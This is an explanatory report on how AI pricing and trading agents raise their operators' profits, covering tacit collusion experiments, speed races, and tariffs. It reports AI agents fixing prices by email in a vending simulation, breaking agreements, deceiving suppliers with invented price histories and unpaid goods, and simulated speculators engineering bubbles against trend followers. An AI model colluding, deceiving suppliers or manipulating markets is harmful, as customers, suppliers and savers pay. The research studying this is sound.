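The profit index is 0 under full competition and 1 when the sellers earn as much as a monopolist would. Across a wide range of learning settings, it settled between 0.70 and 0.90. In the most closely studied version it was 0.85, which would give each drinks company about $320 a day instead of the $223 it would earn under full competition.

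High profits alone do not prove collusion, so the researchers also tested whether the programs punished price cuts. They forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. In a typical case, where both had been charging $1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price about 13 per cent, to roughly $1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Undercutting lowered the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, which made punishment impossible, prices fell close to the competitive level.

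The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. In many experiments with human sellers, tacit collusion was rare with three sellers and almost never occurred with four, although some later experiments found more of it. Differences between the sellers weakened collusion only slightly. When one seller's costs were half the other's, the index was still 0.76.

Not every learning program behaves like this. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, lists several studies that dispute whether such results show real coordination, some because programs that experiment too little can get stuck at high prices by accident. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven other learning methods in every combination, in a market with identical products where the cheapest seller got every sale. After 10 million periods, 25 of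 the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price. Collusion therefore depends on the learning method and the market, and a company that automates its prices with older software will not necessarily end up colluding.

A more practical objection is that the programs learn slowly. With middling settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, which would be about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. The researchers replied that profits began to rise much earlier, and that a company could train its program in a simulation before using it. They tested this idea by pairing programs that had each trained with a different partner. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what the programs had learned applied only to their old partner. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. In financial markets, millions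 of trades can take place in days or hours. In *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, Rogelberg (2025) reports a Wharton study of price-fixing by simulated trading bots.

### Language models need no training period

Language models weaken the objection about speed, because they are already trained on vast amounts of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents based on GPT-4 in the same two-seller market. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention cooperation or retaliation, or that the competitor was also a computer. Prices reached high levels within each 300-period run.

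The wording of the instructions made a large difference. The profit prompt told the agent to explore different strategies but not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually brings more sales. Over 21 runs of each, the undercutting prompt led to an average price of about $1.69, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The profit prompt led to even higher prices, and to profits close to a monopolist's. Agents with the profit prompt could also state, when asked, that lower prices increase sales, so the extra sentence about undercutting seems to have changed what the agents focused on.

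Fish and colleagues looked for the reason in the agents' notes. Agents with the profit prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulations to an earlier period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. It charged about 4 cents more on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about 4 cents. These effects on a single decision are small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so avoiding price wars is probably only part of the explanation.

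The agents also responded slightly to each other's prices. With the profit prompt, a 10-cent cut by one seller was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next period, compared with about a fifth of a cent with the undercutting prompt. This pattern is consistent with rewards and punishments, but it is weaker evidence than Calvano and colleagues' experiment, in which the researchers forced the price cut.

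The problem persists in newer models. When Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt, the average price was $1.79, and profits were about 43 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found milder results. With the profit prompt, prices exceeded the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs but exceeded the monopoly level in only about 5 per cent. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level.

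A shopkeeper who wanted to obey the law might ask a model whether it would collude before using it to set prices. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, it replied that it would not and that collusion was illegal and unethical in many places. Several shopkeepers could each get this assurance, adopt the model in good faith and still overcharge their customers, with no agreement for a court to find. Riemer, Tosato and colleagues argue that AI agents are already good enough at colluding without an agreement to undermine antitrust law.

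### Does it survive when the sellers differ?

These laboratory markets are much simpler than real ones. Calvano and colleagues note that a real seller often cannot tell why a rival has lowered its price. The rival may be trying to take customers, or its costs may have fallen. Punishing a harmless cut could start a pointless price war. Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and gave one seller a better product, and prices still stayed high. But both sellers in those tests used the same model, whereas real competitors may buy different software and have different information.

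Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied these conditions one at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by instructing it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
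| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One language-model agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Two of these results follow from how tacit collusion works. A short-sighted seller gives little weight to future punishment, so it has more reason to undercut. A seller that sees little of its rival's past prices cannot reliably detect a cut, so its threat to retaliate is weak. Keppo and colleagues' formal model predicted both effects. Mixing a language model with a Q-learning program had a similar result because the two never settled into a shared pattern.

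Customers faced high prices even when the competing models differed in ability. The larger model settled on a high price, and the smaller one followed it. A small shop that upgraded to a better model would therefore not necessarily start a price war with a more advanced competitor.

The effect of patience also depends on how the operator describes it. When Fish and colleagues told their agents that profit now is better than profit later, the average price fell only from $1.689 to $1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. When Keppo and colleagues gave two agents short horizons, the agents priced competitively. A general remark about the value of early profits may prompt a model to consider the future as much as to discount it.

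Lee tested whether buying from different AI companies made a difference. Four sellers competed in each market, using the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek with reasoning at its lowest setting. Lee ran each of 11 model combinations 20 times, with 200 periods per run. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek.

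The OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, earned no collusive profit because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that too many customers stopped buying. The profit index measures how much sellers gain from high prices, so here it would understate customers' losses. Customers can be worse off than under a monopoly even when sellers earn no more than they would under competition.

Mixing the models did not lower the index on average. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini opened with the highest price and settled highest. Markets that included Claude were less collusive, because Claude opened lower and followed its rivals down. Only the market where each seller used a model from a different one of the four companies was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. When two of the four sellers used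 GPT-5 nano, prices never settled.

These findings conflict less with Keppo and colleagues' than they first seem to. Two models from different companies can still have the same goal and receive the same price information, which is enough for each to respond to the other. Keppo and colleagues found the largest reductions when they changed the goal, the information or the type of algorithm. Customers would probably gain little from a rule that only required sellers to use different brands of AI.

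How a company connects a model to its shop may affect prices as much as which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues had some agents set one price every period after reading the full history of their own and their rivals' prices. These agents kept prices high even in the market where the cheapest seller gets every sale. Other agents read only a summary and chose a set of probabilities for different prices every 25 periods. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level. They are also much cheaper to run, so some sellers might choose them just to save money.

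### Who collects the extra profit?

Sellers that raise prices can earn less than a rival that undercuts them, because even a small undercut takes some of their customers. In Lee's four-seller market, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. If one seller charges $1.50 while the other three stay at $2.05, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 per potential customer, while each other seller's profit falls to 0.08.

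DeepSeek earned the most in Lee's mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 nano. Gemini did the most to keep prices high but earned the least of the three models that colluded. Its rivals charged a few cents less, and once the market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. Economists have long predicted this pattern among human companies, where the price leader loses sales to followers that benefit from the high price without having to maintain it.

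Fish and colleagues found something similar when an agent with the profit prompt competed against one with the undercutting prompt. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the undercutting agent charged less than its rival and earned more. An operator therefore has some reason to choose a more aggressive agent, and if every operator did so, prices would fall. In these experiments they would not have fallen to the competitive level, since two GPT-4 agents with the undercutting prompt still averaged $1.69.

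Language-model agents can also profit from slower software. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, the agents undercut older learning programs that were still testing high prices. This gives a company a reason to adopt such agents even if its competitors have not, and customers may get lower prices for a while. Once competitors adopt similar agents, the undercutting may stop.

### When the agents can write to each other

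Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, has found more open price-fixing. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can in a year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models can email one another under pseudonyms. Agreeing by email to fix prices is explicit collusion, which competition law already forbids.

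Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in the Arena and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a later model, Opus 4.8, still joined cartels but did so less often. Cartels then became more common again with Fable 5. In other business simulations, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* counted price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5, compared with 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to coordinate, but after Andon Labs adjusted for this, its rate of emails about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

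Some of the agreements were short-lived. In a game in July 2026, the models were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that the others agreed and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Sol broke the agreement to attract customers from the other sellers, but those customers saved only one cent a bottle on the agreed price.

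In September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude at all, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games and finished with $10,530 on average, about $2,400 more than the runner-up. But all three deceived their suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. The models may have stopped fixing prices without becoming more honest in general. Four games are too few to show that the tendency to collude has gone, especially since it fell and rose again between earlier models.

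### What happens in real markets

Automated pricing was common before language models. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of sellers had automated their prices by 2015. Fish and colleagues mention that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have since adopted generative AI for pricing. Public data on these newer systems is scarce, so most field evidence is about older pricing software.

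German petrol stations provide the most direct test. According to Lee's summary of Assad and colleagues (2024), profit margins rose when both stations in a local two-station market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand forecasting alone should have benefited a single adopter too. The stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so the researchers had to infer the dates from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. They also could not inspect the software to confirm that it punished rivals' price cuts.

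Studies of online shops also suggest that competing pricing agents can raise prices. Lee cites Musolff's (2022) evidence of pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023) found that prices can rise for all sellers when only some of them have faster pricing technology. Suppose one shop can change its prices every hour and another only once a week. The slower shop gains little from a price cut that the faster one will match within an hour, so it may not make the cut. Customers can then pay more even if neither shop has learned to punish the other for cutting prices.

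Fish and colleagues also cite research by Adams and colleagues (2026), which found that markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing. That does not establish how much of the growth came from weaker competition. Better software could raise markups by finding customers willing to pay more, and companies with growing market power may be more likely to invest in it.

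Shared software can coordinate prices more directly. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to landlords, and the US Department of Justice sued it in 2024 over its use of private data from competing landlords. Keppo and colleagues see their experiment on unequal data as support for the theory behind the case, because prices were closest to the monopoly level when both sellers could see each other's past prices. In a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. The case concerned a common supplier and pooled information, so it is not evidence that independent agents will reach high prices on their own.

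An agent can also raise its operator's profit by setting each customer's price according to how much that customer seems willing to pay. In the earlier example, the seller's machines cost $60, and it earned $180 by charging $90 and selling only to the six buyers who valued one at $100. If an agent could tell those six apart from the four who valued one at $70, it could charge the six $99 and the four $69. All ten would buy and there would be no deadweight loss, but the seller would earn $270 and the buyers' combined gain would fall from $60 to $10.

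Real companies know less about their customers, so the effects are more mixed. The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra ran a pricing experiment with the recruitment website ZipRecruiter and used machine learning to tailor prices to its paying employers. They estimated that tailored prices raised profit by 19 per cent compared with the best single price. More than 60 per cent of the customers benefited, but customers as a group were worse off because the others paid much more.

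That experiment involved one company's prices. When companies compete, tailored pricing can benefit customers, because rival agents can use the same data to offer discounts to each other's most loyal customers. The discounts will not last if the agents respond to every such offer with one of their own and learn to stop targeting each other's customers.

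## How do AI trading systems enrich their owners, and who pays?

A trading system can make money by serving other investors or by taking money from them, and many do both. The best measurements come from high-speed trading, where a few firms win most of the races to act on public news, and other investors pay slightly more to trade. In simulations, learning programs have also earned extra profit by colluding and by creating price bubbles. Language-model agents now trade real money for members of the public, and in the largest published record, most of them lost money.

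### Where trading profits come from

Some firms, called market makers, profit by supplying liquidity, which means standing ready to trade whenever someone else wants to. Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at $99.99 and to sell it at $100.01. A pension fund sells it a share, and a minute later a saver buys one from it. The firm earns the 2-cent difference, called the spread, and both customers trade immediately without having to find each other.

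Other firms profit by finding information. The copper agent in the earlier example bought ahead of a shortage, which raised the price early and gave factories a reason to use less copper and mines a reason to dig more. The agent's profit still comes from the people who sold too soon, and how much everyone else benefits depends on how early the agent buys. A mine can use three months' warning of a shortage, but it can't change its plans overnight. An agent that works out the news the night before it is published may still earn just as much as one that works it out three months ahead.

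A firm can also profit by reacting first to news that everyone can see. The price would have adjusted a fraction of a second later without the firm's trades, so they add almost no information to the market. Nearly all of the firm's gain is a transfer from slower traders.

### Races lasting millionths of a second

Suppose the price of share futures jumps in Chicago, and a London share that a market maker is offering for £10.00 is now worth £10.02. The market maker tries to cancel its offer while faster firms try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the firm whose message arrives first gets the whole gain. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping.

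Ordinary market records leave out failed orders, so they don't show who lost a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include failed orders, for nine weeks in autumn 2015. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest London-listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22 per cent of the value traded in these shares.

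The average race was worth only about £2. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, and three of them won about 55 per cent. The six took about 80 per cent of the liquidity taken in races but supplied only 42 per cent of it, so on balance they were taking from slower traders.

Investors who never take part in a race still pay for it, because market makers lose money whenever a faster firm snipes them and charge everyone a wider spread to compensate. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at about 0.5 basis points (hundredths of 1 per cent) of the value traded outside races, or about £53 on a £1 million order. The average spread was just over 3 basis points, so ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity by about 17 per cent. Aquilina and colleagues also estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's share markets, extrapolating from data that are now more than ten years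 old.

The winners do not keep all of this, because they spend heavily on microwave links, undersea cables and computers next to the exchange. As with Posner's monopolies, competition for the gain uses up part of it. But according to the New York Fed's *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides, the arms race has left the opportunities roughly constant. Faster equipment changes who wins, but prices keep jumping, and each jump leaves somebody's offer briefly out of date.

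### Auctions instead of races

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with auctions held at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive during each interval and process them together at a single price.

This would remove most of the advantage of being slightly faster. A firm that is 10 microseconds ahead of the market maker could act alone only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which is one ten-thousandth of it. If the news arrived earlier, the market maker could cancel its £10.00 offer before the auction. If it didn't, the fast firms would all bid in the same auction, competing on price rather than speed, which would push the price towards £10.02.

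Defenders of high-speed trading point out that automation has made trading cheaper. Aquilina and colleagues agree, but note that most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over millionths of a second. Batch auctions would keep the automation, so the earlier savings are not a strong argument against them. How much more they would save is less certain, because the 17 per cent estimate assumes that market makers would pass on all the money they stopped losing to snipers.

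Batch auctions would not affect firms that profit from information nobody else has. Competition normally limits those profits, because informed traders bid against each other until the price reflects most of what they know.

### Programs that learn to trade less aggressively

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether learning programs would keep competing in this way. They extended Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model of share trading. At the start of each period, a few informed speculators learn what an asset is worth. Noise traders place random orders unrelated to the asset's value, as a fund might when it needs cash to pay pensions. A third group buys more when the price falls and less when it rises, without using information about value. A market maker sees the combined orders and sets the price, trying to keep both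 its pricing errors and its unsold stock small.

An informed speculator has to trade carefully, because a large order moves the price and reveals what the speculator knows. Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. In this simplified version, the noise traders' orders average out to zero and the market maker doesn't change its pricing rule.

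| Orders | Rise in price | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy 4,000 shares | $8.00 | $16,000 each |
| Both buy 3,000 shares | $6.00 | $18,000 each |
| One buys 4,500, the other 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

When both buy 4,000 shares, neither can gain by changing its order alone, so this is the competitive outcome. Each would earn more if both bought 3,000, but either could then earn even more by raising its own order to 4,500. The two drinks companies faced the same incentive. When both buy 3,000, the price is also less accurate, ending $6 below the share's true value instead of $4.

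Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs, the trial-and-error method that Calvano and colleagues used for pricing. The programs could not communicate, and each remembered only the previous period's price and asset value. They still earned more than speculators would if they competed with each other, in one of two ways depending on the market.

Where there was little noise trading and prices did not track value closely, the programs learned to punish aggressive trading. They had no access to their rivals' orders, so they had to infer them from the price. If the price moved much further than restrained orders would explain, all the programs traded aggressively for a while and earned less. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy.

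Dou and colleagues proved that even fully rational speculators could not sustain such a strategy in markets where there is a lot of noise trading or where prices follow value closely, because two necessary conditions cannot both hold in those markets. The price has to be informative enough to reveal that someone has traded too much, and the speculators' orders must move it little enough to leave a profit worth protecting.

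The programs made extra profit in those markets too, because of a flaw in how they learned. Large orders have more variable results than small ones, since a burst of noise trading can turn a good trade into a heavy loss. Suppose a cautious order reliably earns 10, while an aggressive one earns 52 half the time and loses 30 otherwise, for an average of 11. A program that estimates the aggressive order at 11 tries it and loses 30. If each new result counts for 15 per cent of the estimate, the estimate falls to 0.85 × 11 − 0.15 × 30 = 4.85.

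The program now chooses the cautious order. It updates only the entries it uses, so the mistaken estimate of 4.85 stays in the table and is rarely corrected. The effect of a lucky result does not last in the same way, because the program keeps using the aggressive order and later losses lower the estimate. If each result counted for only 1 per cent, the first loss would lower the estimate to 10.59 and the program would keep using the aggressive order. In the simulations, too, programs that gave more weight to recent results were more biased and earned higher collusive profits.

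In both kinds of market, collusion reduced liquidity and made prices less accurate. Programs that used price triggers profited mainly at the expense of investors who respond only to price, while programs that held back because of the learning bias profited mainly at the expense of noise traders. Reducing the noise in the market strengthened collusion through price triggers but weakened collusion through the learning bias, so a reform aimed at one could encourage the other.

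Dou and colleagues present their simulations of simple trading programs as a proof of concept. The programs all used the same algorithm and settings, which made collusion easier. A firm with a better algorithm could exploit rivals that were trading too cautiously. Dou and colleagues think this is unlikely because the rivals would upgrade too, and everyone's profits would shrink. The speed races are a reason to doubt that argument, since firms there spent heavily to get ahead even though their rivals did the same.

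Goldstein (2026) wrote in slides for a European Central Bank forum that he and his colleagues rely on simulations because there is too little data on how AI traders behave in real markets. He added that early theoretical work suggests people may still have the advantage over trading algorithms in many cases.

### Creating bubbles for trend followers

Q-learning programs like these react to the last price. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) describes later work in which Dou and Goldstein gave AI speculators the ability to plan, so that they could take into account how a trade today would change the market they faced later. The simulated market also contained trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who could bet against a mispriced share but lacked the money to correct its price fully.

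The speculators learned to create a bubble and sell before it burst. For example, suppose a share is worth $100. The speculators buy together at an average of $105, which pushes the price to $110. Trend followers respond to the rise by buying, and the speculators sell to them at an average of $115 before the price falls back to $100. The speculators gain $10 a share, the people who first sold to them gain $5, and the trend followers lose $15. The scheme also works in reverse, with the speculators driving the price too low and buying from trend followers who sell as it falls.

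*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why such a scheme is hard to sustain. Once the bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others do. And if one sells so early that no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing it. The simulated speculators overcame both problems without communicating, by using a more elaborate set of price triggers. When trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that made the market much less stable.

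*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) traces the basic idea to work that predates AI trading, in which De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed that rational speculators may amplify the buying of trend followers instead of correcting it. When trading programs reach such a strategy separately, there is no agreement for a court to find, as with pricing agents.

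In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) expects the imbalance to become more general. He argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. He thinks this could make prices harder to interpret, even for central banks.

Some of the trend followers may be AI agents. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had language-model agents trade with each other in a simulated auction. The agents predicted that recent price changes would continue, and their trading reproduced the bubbles seen in experiments with people. A household that hands its savings to such an agent could therefore lose money to a more sophisticated one.

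### How language-model agents do with real money

Many investors already consult AI, but fewer let it trade. In a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, 62 per cent used AI tools for investment decisions and 22 per cent for help with portfolio decisions. Klement (2026) wrote in November, in *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, that AI-driven investing was not yet a major share of market activity.

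The largest public record of agents trading users' own money comes from the company that ran the agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that users funded with the cryptocurrency ether. For 21 days in February and March 2026, a Qwen3 model traded each account in a market of 12 memecoins, which are tokens with little value beyond their popularity. Only 16.2 per cent of the accounts made a profit, and the median account ended with about 49 per cent of its starting value.

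Users withdrew 92 per cent of the ether they had put in, so as a group they lost much less than the median account did. This suggests that much of what the typical account lost went to a minority of other users. Other evidence suggests that fees also took a share. Each trade carried a fee of 2.3 per cent, of which 2 percentage points went to the protocol that ran the market. At that rate, an agent that traded its entire balance 30 times would lose half of it even if prices never moved. On about $20 million of trading, the fees would come to roughly $460,000.

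A second group of agents run by the same company bet on the prices of cryptocurrencies and other assets, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Over four days in August 2026, they made money on 41 per cent of completed trades, compared with 50 per cent for a sample of retail traders on the same exchange. Over a week, 15 per cent of the active agents made a profit, compared with 53 per cent of the retail accounts. The group would have lost money even if trading had been free, so high fees were not the main cause of its losses.

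Many of these agents chased trends. They took positions in the direction of a recent sharp price move about two and a half times as often as chance would predict, and the move did not continue over the next four hours. They also borrowed enough to make a typical position about five times their stake, even when the market was volatile, so volatile markets wiped out more of their positions than calm ones did.

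Agents have not shown much skill with ordinary shares either, though these are a less harsh test than memecoins and borrowed money. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six small and mid-size models trade shares in 56 large American companies in replays of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. Agents saw each headline only after the minute it was published. Wang then split each agent's return into what it would have earned by holding the market and common styles of share, and alpha, the remainder attributed to skill in choosing shares.

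None of the 91 runs produced statistically significant alpha, and in the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78 per cent of the return. Wang also compared each decision with a random pick from the same sector on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 would mean no skill. The agents favoured companies with good news, but in tests with two of the models, they earned just as much when they saw no headlines.

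Timing helps explain why the news was of so little use. Wang tested a simple rule of buying shares after good earnings news and betting against them after bad news. The rule appeared to earn 0.32 per cent per trade when Wang matched headlines to closing prices by date. But many of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so a real trader could not have used them in time. When Wang matched them by publication time, the rule lost about 0.07 per cent per trade. In the 2026 data, no measurable gain was left an hour after a headline appeared. Those who profit from public news have usually done so before a slow agent acts on it.

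Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Inside the Trading Loop*. Their simulated account gained 34.5 per cent between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4 per cent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. However, the account was running on fixed backup rules rather than the language models' analysis, and it had a deeper temporary loss than the fund. One account over less than six months is also weak evidence of skill, since in Wang's tests two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

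These studies cover agents that the public can use or researchers can test. They do not show what hedge funds earn from private systems with better data and faster connections, and a fund with a profitable system has good reason to keep it secret. A member of the public who buys an agent for its trading skill has little evidence that it will beat a cheap index fund.

### When many agents sell at once

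Agents can also lose money for their own users by acting alike. The accounts in the memecoin market all used the same model, and on 1 March 2026 nearly half of the active ones bought the same token within an hour. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated what might happen if such agents managed ordinary savings. The simulation combined actual stock returns of 20 large American companies with AI advisers built on a few language models. Each adviser checked its client's risk every day and traded immediately. Half of the advisers followed a volatility target. If a client's target is 12 per cent and market volatility rises to 24 per cent, the adviser sells half of the client's shares. The sales push prices down and raise volatility, which leads other advisers to sell.

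Kohli found that in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods, the agents' own trading pushed the market down by about 1.4 per cent when they managed 5 per cent of the market, and by about 2.2 per cent when they managed 15 per cent. These falls were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those caused by older automated advisers, which assessed shares in the same way but reviewed each client once a month, on different days. The ratio is imprecise, with a margin of about 0.8 either way when the agents managed 5 per cent of the market.

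The agents sold everything at once because their risk rules responded to the same signal, not because they relied on a few AI companies. When many agents share an opinion, they mostly move money from one company's shares to another's, which has little effect on the market as a whole. Spreading clients across more AI companies therefore made almost no difference to market-wide selling. It did help when someone corrupted a single company's model, because fewer agents then acted on the false information.

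Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents managing 10 per cent of the market. The agents made the 2020 crash about 8.6 percentage points deeper but did not make the low points of 2008 or 2022 any lower. In those slower declines, they sold early and started buying again before the bottom.

Three measures combined reduced the worst falls in the simulation by 63 per cent: setting different risk limits for different clients, spreading sales over several days, and pausing when agents collectively accounted for too much of the trading. Clients were no worse off on average. A platform might still hesitate to slow its own sales, because its clients could end up selling after other platforms' clients. The simulation assumes that AI advisers manage far more of the market than they seem to now, so the danger it describes is a possible future one.

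Unlike sniping or collusion, a sell-off of this kind can happen without anyone seeking an advantage. Investors with spare cash profit by buying cheaply when the agents sell, but some of the agents' own clients lose money.

### What pension savers stand to lose

Before costs, investors as a group earn the market's return, so a firm that beats the market by trading does so at the expense of investors who do worse than the market. A pension saver in an index fund holds the whole market and rarely trades, so a better-informed firm has few chances to profit from that saver. Savers are more exposed if their fund manager picks shares, or if they trade on old news themselves.

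Speed races cost each saver very little. A worker with £100,000 in a fund that trades half of its holdings each year would lose about £2.65 a year to the races, at the rate Aquilina and colleagues measured in London. Larger investors, such as Norway's sovereign wealth fund, pay in proportion to how much they trade. Few savers would notice this cost or campaign against it, while the handful of firms that win the races have a strong interest in keeping them.

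A crash could cost some savers far more, and an index fund would not protect them. In Kohli's replay of 2020, the 20 companies' shares fell by about 40 per cent without the agents and about 48 per cent with them. A retiring worker with $100,000 in those shares who had to sell at the bottom would have received about $51,700 instead of $60,300. A 30-year-old who kept contributing would have bought shares at lower prices in those weeks and could have come out ahead once prices recovered.

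## What happens when AI agents pursue one nation's advantage?

An AI agent working for a government can raise national income by making the country more productive or by taking income from other countries. A large country can do the latter with tariffs, and economists worked out the best tariff rate for the country imposing it long before AI. The gain usually disappears once other countries retaliate. In simulations, agents bargaining for their own countries have signed deals that shrank other countries' markets, and unenforced climate promises did little to cut emissions. So far, governments seem to use AI mainly for advice, and they compete more openly over access to AI itself.

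### How a large country gains from a tariff

A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. When they improve, the same exports pay for more imports. When a large country buys less, foreign suppliers lower their prices, but a small country buys too little to change world prices.

Suppose a large country makes no electric motors and imports 30 million a year at $90 each. It then imposes a 25 per cent tariff. Foreign suppliers cut their price to $80 to keep some of their sales, and the tariff adds $20, so buyers pay $100 and imports fall to 20 million a year.

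| Group | Gain or loss per year |
|---|---|
| The country's treasury | +$400 million |
| The country's motor buyers | −$250 million |
| Foreign suppliers | −$250 million |
| World total | −$100 million |

The country as a whole gains $150 million, because foreign suppliers bear half of each $20 tariff by accepting a lower price. Those suppliers lose $100 million more than the country gains, and this difference is a deadweight loss. An economics textbook from Macmillan calls such a tariff a "beggar thy neighbor" policy, which moves income from foreigners to the home country and leaves the world poorer.

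The best tariff for the country depends on how strongly suppliers react to the price:

best tariff = 1 / ε

Here ε is the elasticity of foreign export supply, the percentage by which foreigners reduce their exports when the price they receive falls by 1 per cent. In the example it is 4 at the price of $80, so the best tariff is 1/4, or 25 per cent.

The formula follows from what one more motor costs the country. The supplier charges $80 for it, but the extra demand also slightly raises the price of all the other motors, adding 80/ε, or $20, to the country's total bill. So the country gains from another motor only if somebody there values it at more than $100. Individual buyers ignore their own effect on the price, so without a tariff they buy more motors than is best for the country. The 25 per cent tariff makes each of them pay the full $100.

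If suppliers can easily sell elsewhere, ε is high and the best tariff is low. For a small country, the best tariff is close to zero. *The Terms-of-Trade Effect and a Nationally Optimal Tariff*, a chapter of an open textbook, explains that when ε is low, suppliers have little choice about where to sell, so a large importer can extract more from them. The finance ministry's tax on mineral exports in the earlier example works the same way, except that the foreign buyers are the ones with few alternatives.

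Estimates for real countries suggest that a country gains most from fairly low tariffs. *Fiscal Limits to Protectionism* (Pujolas and Rossbach, 2026) uses a model of world trade to study the tariffs that the United States imposed in 2025. In the model, if the country's 15 largest trading partners did not respond, the United States would gain most from tariffs averaging 9.5 per cent. A 9 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, for example, would be worth $33 billion a year to Americans compared with free trade between the two countries.

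A government that asked an AI agent to raise as much tariff revenue as possible instead would get very different advice. Revenue from Chinese goods peaks at a tariff of 26 per cent, so the agent would recommend that rate. The tariff would bring in $123 billion a year but leave the United States about $14 billion worse off overall.

### What retaliation does to the gain

Now suppose the motor suppliers all belong to one other country, which is as large as the first and buys batteries from it on the same terms. The table shows how each country's annual income changes compared with free trade.

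| | Country B keeps free trade | Country B imposes a 25% tariff |
|---|---|---|
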